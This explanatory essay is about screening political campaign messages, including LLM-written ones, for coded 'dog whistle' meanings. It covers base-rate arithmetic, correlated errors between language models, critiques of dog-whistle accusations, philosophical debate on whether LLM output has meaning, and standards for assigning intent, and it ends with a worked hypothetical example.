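Even a fairly good screening tool can flag more ordinary messages than double-coded ones, because ordinary messages are far more common.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 campaign messages are double-coded, by design or by accident. A screen with 80% recall catches 8 of the 10. If its false positive rate is 10%, it also flags 99 of the 990 ordinary messages. Only 8 of the 107 flagged messages are real cases, so the screen's precision is about 7%.

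The evaluator then puts all 107 flagged messages through a reader test. Suppose this test also has 80% recall, but a false positive rate of only 5%. On average it confirms 6.4 of the 8 real cases and wrongly confirms about 5 of the 99 ordinary messages. Precision rises to about 56%, but recall across both tests falls to 64%, because each test misses some real cases.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer and makes it easy to try other starting points. The odds that a message is double-coded start at 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies them by the test's recall divided by its false positive rate, which is 8 for the screen and 16 for the reader test. After positive results on both, the odds are 128 to 99.

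| Share of messages that are double-coded | Precision after the screen | Precision after both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 56% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% | 93% |

Nobody knows which row best describes real campaign messages. Wan and colleagues found codes in about 0.35% of ordinary restaurant reviews, but that rate may not apply to campaigns because diners and politicians have different reasons to hide what they mean. A precision of 56% is good enough for deciding which messages to investigate further, but far too low for publicly accusing a candidate.

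### When both tests make the same mistake

The 56% figure assumes that the two tests' errors are independent, so that an ordinary message that fools the screen is no more likely than any other to fool the reader test. Suppose instead that 30% of the ordinary messages that fooled the screen also fool the reader test. About 30 of them then get through instead of 5, and precision falls to about 18%. This could happen even if the reader test still wrongly flagged only 5% of ordinary messages overall. (Dependence can help with the real cases. If both tests catch the same eight obvious ones, total recall stays at 80%.)

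Shared errors are a particular danger when an evaluator screens messages with one LLM and simulates the readers with another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with one-third for random guessing. Mistakes were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

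*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper suggests overlapping training data and similar fine-tuning and designs as possible causes, but the correlations alone are not enough to tell these causes apart.

Neither study tested coded language, but the same problem could arise there. Models that learned from the same news stories and public glossary may all flag an innocent use of "cosmopolitan" and miss a code that appeared last month. Checking a message with a second model from a different company therefore adds little independent evidence. Human readers are a better check, though they may have read the same news stories and make some of the same mistakes.

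An evaluator can measure the dependence between the two tests by running both on messages that people have carefully checked and found ordinary, then counting how many both tests flag. An LLM should not do the checking. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

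### Accusations that nobody can refute

People who look for hidden meanings can find ones that are not there. Critics of dog-whistle accusations have long made this complaint, and it is partly right.

In the Quillette article *Whistling in the Dark*, George Case objects to what he calls "rigged logic." Politicians get into trouble for saying something extreme, but also for saying something moderate, because they are accused of disguising an extreme view. Case cites the Canadian politician Jagmeet Singh, who in 2022 described blaming new immigrants for the rising cost of living as a dog-whistle type of argument. Evidence could show whether immigration raises prices, but calling the claim a dog whistle makes it easy to skip that question.

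Blake Smith's complaint in *Understanding and Misunderstanding Dog Whistling* (Quillette, 2018) is more about method. Smith argues that a hostile enough interpreter could take praise for a hardworking Black man as an allusion to the stereotype that Black people are lazy. Smith draws on the literary scholar Eve Kosofsky Sedgwick, who warned fellow left-wing academics that constant suspicion made them find what they feared everywhere, yet left them baffled when their opponents won elections. LLM screens have a similar problem, because a capable model prompted to find a second meaning can nearly always supply one.

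Barta (2021), in *The Dog-whistle/Wolf-cry Dialectic*, explains why these disputes rarely end. An accusation may be reasonable, but it concerns what the speaker privately intended, so nobody can verify or refute it without a confession or a great deal of other data. Listeners who missed the coded meaning think the accuser is crying wolf, and the accuser may then suspect them of covering for the speaker.

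*‘Dog whistles’ are not real*, by Doyle, goes further and denies that dog whistles exist, partly because genuine bigots tend to be open about their views. This is hard to reconcile with Albertson's hymn experiments or with Atwater's account of how politicians replaced open racial language. Even if most bigots are open about their views, a politician who also needs other people's votes has a reason to hide them. Scott Alexander's position is easier to defend. In an essay quoted in the forum thread *Dog Whistles are stupid*, Alexander accepts that dog whistles exist but complains that merely sounding like one has become an offense.

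The main reply to the critics is that the device is meant to provide deniability. If evaluators demanded proof from the text alone, a sender could escape by choosing words that allow a denial, as a competent sender would anyway. This is a good reason not to treat missing proof as evidence of innocence, but missing proof isn't evidence of guilt either, because an innocent sender's text would also lack it.

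An accuser can avoid Case's trap by making a claim that could turn out to be false. For example, the accuser might claim that hostel opponents see a meaning in a phrase that other residents miss. If so, the two groups should explain the sentence differently, and a plain paraphrase should remove most of the difference. If neither happens, the accuser should drop the claim. This claim about audiences does not depend on the speaker's intention, which Barta rightly says is hard to establish.

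A flagged message is harder to judge when the supposed in-group says it heard no coded meaning. Albertson's article for The Conversation took such denials by Trump supporters at face value. The legal scholar Ian Haney-López argues in Demos' *How Trump Both Stokes and Obscures His Supporters’ Racial Resentment* that the code also hides its meaning from its target audience, so that racially anxious people can deny to themselves that race agitates them. He may be right, but then supporters would deny hearing a coded appeal whether or not there was one, so their denials aren't evidence for either side. The evaluator instead has to test whether the phrase works as a covert appeal.

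### Innocent histories and ordinary speakers

Context can rule out a coded meaning even for a phrase well known for having one. In *Dog Whistles, Covertly Coded Speech, and the Practices that Enable Them*, the philosopher Anne Quaranto imagines constitutional scholars discussing whether the Tenth Amendment lets states set their own rules on face masks. A speaker who said "states' rights" in that discussion might be unable to send the coded racist message even on purpose, because the phrase has another obvious use there.

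Crooked Timber's *Political Dog-whistles Don’t Have An Off-Switch For The Dog-whistle Part* (2012) argues that people who have earned distrust by not saying what they mean must work harder to convince others that they now mean only what they say. In terms of Bayes' rule, they start with lower prior odds of being sincere. Lowering those odds is fair for a politician with a documented habit, but much less fair when the reason is the person's party or church.

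False alarms can also fall heavily on one group. Suppose that 50 of the 990 ordinary messages come from Pentecostal churches, whose members quote hymns all the time, and that the screen flags 30 of them. If it also flags 69 of the other 940, its overall false positive rate is 10%, but the rate is 60% for the churches and about 7% for everyone else. An evaluator should measure false positives separately for groups whose normal vocabulary overlaps with known codes.

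A correct flag can also do harm, and finding a code does not establish that anyone did something wrong. Gay speakers used the phrase "friend of Dorothy" to identify themselves safely to one another, and a system that publicly decoded it would have exposed them. Some American hospitals page "Dr. Strong" when they need security staff to deal with a combative patient. Visitors who hear the announcement miss its second meaning, but the hospital is not doing anything wrong by using it.

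### Whether AI text can carry an intended meaning

When someone asks an LLM for a leaflet with coded language, the prompt shows what they wanted. Intent is less clear when the LLM writes a coded phrase that nobody requested.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that such a phrase has no meaning, coded or ordinary. Their premises are that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that LLMs have no such intentions.

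To support the claim about intentions, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a speaker who says "A bat is stuck in the window," believing that the object is an animal, while everybody else can see that it is a baseball bat. The listeners will naturally think the speaker is talking about sports equipment. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that the speaker said something false, which suggests that the speaker's intention determined what "bat" meant.

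They argue that LLMs lack such intentions because training only teaches a model to predict the next fragment of text. Software first converts the fragments into numbers, which supposedly removes information about what people were using the text to do. If English words had completely different meanings but occurred in the same patterns, the trained model would be identical. Readers still find its output meaningful because they pretend that a competent speaker wrote it, as they might with a sentence that an ant had accidentally traced in the sand.

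Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots may well lack communicative intentions but deny that words need them to be meaningful. They imagine a doctor who means to text a child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm," but sends it to a nurse. The nurse gives a patient a test and can reasonably claim to have followed instructions, although the doctor never intended to give the nurse any. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the text was about the child's test and the nurse misunderstood it, so the example is not decisive. Slips of the tongue are a bigger problem for them, because a person who says "cat" while intending to say "dog" has still produced the word "cat," with its usual meaning.

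Stone and Stojnić hold that a word gets its meaning from shared conventions and a chain of earlier uses, and that an LLM's output can belong to such a chain without the model having a mind. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reaches a similar view by drawing on the philosophers Gareth Evans and Ruth Millikan. Evans emphasized a community's practice of using a name, and Millikan emphasized how people have reproduced an expression over time. Communicative intentions may be one way for words to get meaning, but an LLM's words would get theirs in another way. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with its own beliefs and desires.

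Some evidence also goes against the claim that models lose information about what text is for. In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) examined the internal states of six models when someone shared something with them. A simple classifier could use those states to distinguish senders who wanted recognition from those who wanted an evaluation. Three of the models still did not use this information in their default replies.

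But representing a user's intention is different from having one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that even if LLMs can refer to things, it does not follow that they intend to persuade or deceive anyone. Such intentions in people are fairly stable and fit with their other beliefs and goals, and it is doubtful that LLMs have anything comparable.

Quaranto's account of dog whistles suggests how a message could also carry a coded meaning that nobody intended. "Law and order" has a widespread use, in which it means roughly the absence of violence, and a narrower racist use that dates from the years after the Civil War. When both uses fit the context and part of the audience knows the narrower one, a speaker can send the coded message unwittingly. By the same reasoning, so can an LLM, but only with codes that people already use, because the coded meaning comes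 from that existing use.

The dispute makes little difference to a reader test. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people attribute meanings to AI text, so they, like Stone and Stojnić, would expect hostel opponents to find a promise in the "roots" email. They also set aside output that relies on a user's prompt for its meaning, and a campaign that reads an email and decides to send it has its own intentions. An evaluator can avoid the question by writing that certain readers understood the email as a promise, rather than that the model meant one.

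### Intention, foreseeable effect and selection

Assigning responsibility to the people involved requires more than a reader test. An evaluator could apply any of three standards, and each needs different evidence.

| Standard | Question | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Author's intention | Did someone want insiders to get a message that others would miss? | Prompts, standing instructions to the model, edit history, staff messages |
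| Foreseeable effect | Should the sender have expected the audiences to understand it differently? | Reader tests, earlier news reports, complaints and warnings |
| Reason for selection | Did this version win because of how insiders responded? | Test results by audience, discarded versions, delivery choices |

**Author's intention** is the most demanding standard. A prompt that asked for "something the hostel people will get and reporters won't" would prove intent. An edit history is usually weaker evidence. If the model wrote "lived here for years" and a staff member changed it to "put down roots," a person chose the phrase, but perhaps only because it sounded nicer. The standard also handles some cases poorly, because a campaign can meet it with a code that nobody understands, or avoid it by letting software find the code.

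The **foreseeable effect** standard applies to careless senders as well as calculating ones, but it can be too broad. Anyone who knows Saul's argument about "government spending" can foresee that the phrase may activate racial attitudes, but politicians still have to discuss budgets. The standard would be fairer if it took into account whether the sender had an easy alternative. In the Bush advertisement experiment, pictures of Black people that contradicted the stereotype, such as Black families shown during a line about hard work, removed the link between racial attitudes and the vote. The candidate with the "roots" email could even more easily have written "lived here for a long time."

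**Reason for selection** suits automated campaigns, which may have no author with a relevant intention. It extends Millikan's idea that an expression's history of reproduction matters. If software kept a phrase because insiders responded to it, the phrase's function in the campaign was to reach insiders, even if nobody knew. The evaluator can check this by removing the insiders' responses from the test results and counting again. If the phrase still beats the alternatives, it probably won for some other reason, such as its warmth. A single win could also be luck, so the result should hold up in later rounds.

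The standard to use depends on the consequences of the finding. A public accusation of deceit should require intention. A developer deciding whether to change a model, or a campaign deciding whether to withdraw an email, needs only the foreseeable effect or the reason for selection.

### One email from screening to records

Suppose an election monitor has collected 1,000 emails from a regional election. One of them promises to look after "the families who have put down roots here." The monitor does not know how the campaign wrote it. The figures that follow are illustrative.

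The monitor gives an LLM the emails and a year of local news. The LLM flags 107 emails, including this one, and identifies the resemblance to the old slogan "Roots First." If the screen is as accurate as the one in the base-rate example, a typical flagged email has about a 7% chance of being double-coded. The monitor can say that the phrase resembles a slogan used against refugee hostels and deserves a closer look, but publishing the list of 107 would be irresponsible.

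The next step is to test the email on readers. Of 40 hostel opponents who read it, 28 say it promises to block the hostels, compared with 4 of another 40 who read a plain paraphrase. Among other residents, 18 of 350 find the promise in the email and 14 of 350 find it in the paraphrase. Another 350 residents read an explicit promise to block the hostels, and they are clearly less willing to vote for the candidate than those who read the email.

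These results are much stronger than a bare pass, so the 56% figure no longer applies. They support the claim that the phrase leads most hostel opponents to see a promise that nearly all other residents miss, and that many of those residents would care about it. But they don't establish intent, because the candidate may never have heard of the slogan.

The campaign has disclosed which LLM it used, so the monitor runs a paired-audience audit, asking the model for 200 friendly emails to districts with planned hostels and 200 to other districts. "Roots" appears in 9 of the first set and 8 of the second. The model evidently uses the phrase occasionally, and the audit shows no sign that it does so more often for hostel districts, although a sample of this size could miss a difference of 4 percentage points. The campaign's real prompt may also have been different. The result makes it less likely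 that the model tailored the phrase to its readers, but it isn't evidence of the campaign's innocence, since the campaign could have chosen who received the email.

A regulator then obtains the campaign's records. The prompt was for 20 versions of an email about community and did not mention hostels, and nobody edited the result. In tests, the "roots" version got 40 replies from every 500 people in the hostel districts, while ordinary versions got about 20. Elsewhere it did no better than the others, so the software sent it only to the hostel districts. Of the 40 replies, 22 mentioned the hostels. Without those, it would have had 18 and would not have beaten the ordinary versions.

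This supports a finding that the campaign's software selected the phrase because of how hostel opponents responded, but not yet that anyone intended to send them a coded promise.

The staff messages also show that on May 3, a volunteer who had been answering the replies told the campaign manager that people thought the candidate was going to block the hostels. The manager wrote back, "Keep sending it there, and keep it off the website."

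For emails sent after that reply, the regulator can say that the manager intended hostel opponents to receive a promise that other voters would not notice. For emails sent before May 3, the records show selection but not intention. They also don't show that the candidate knew, since the manager replied only to the volunteer. If the manager had instead stopped the emails that day, the same reader test results and reply counts would have come from an accident that the campaign corrected.
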